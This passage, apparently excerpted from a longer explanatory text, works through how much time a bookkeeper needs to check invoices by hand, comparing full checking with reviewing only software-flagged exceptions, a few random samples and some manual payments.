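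A small company could therefore reasonably open all 40 invoices, although the bookkeeper may catch fewer than 90% of errors near the end of an 80-minute session. Full checking is much less practical for a company with 4,000 invoices a month, because it would take about 133 hours a month, close to a full-time job. If the software flagged the same share of invoices, checking only those would take about 23 hours.

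The bookkeeper should also check five random invoices a month for errors that no rule covers. Together with the seven exceptions, this takes 24 minutes. Paying four invoices by hand to stay in practice takes another 20, for a total of 44 minutes a month, or 8.8 hours a year, not counting maintenance.

The company has to take the time for this checking from the bookkeeper's other work. If it asks for all 40 comparisons but allows only 20 minutes, the bookkeeper has time to open only ten invoices, so somebody should decide which ten to check.
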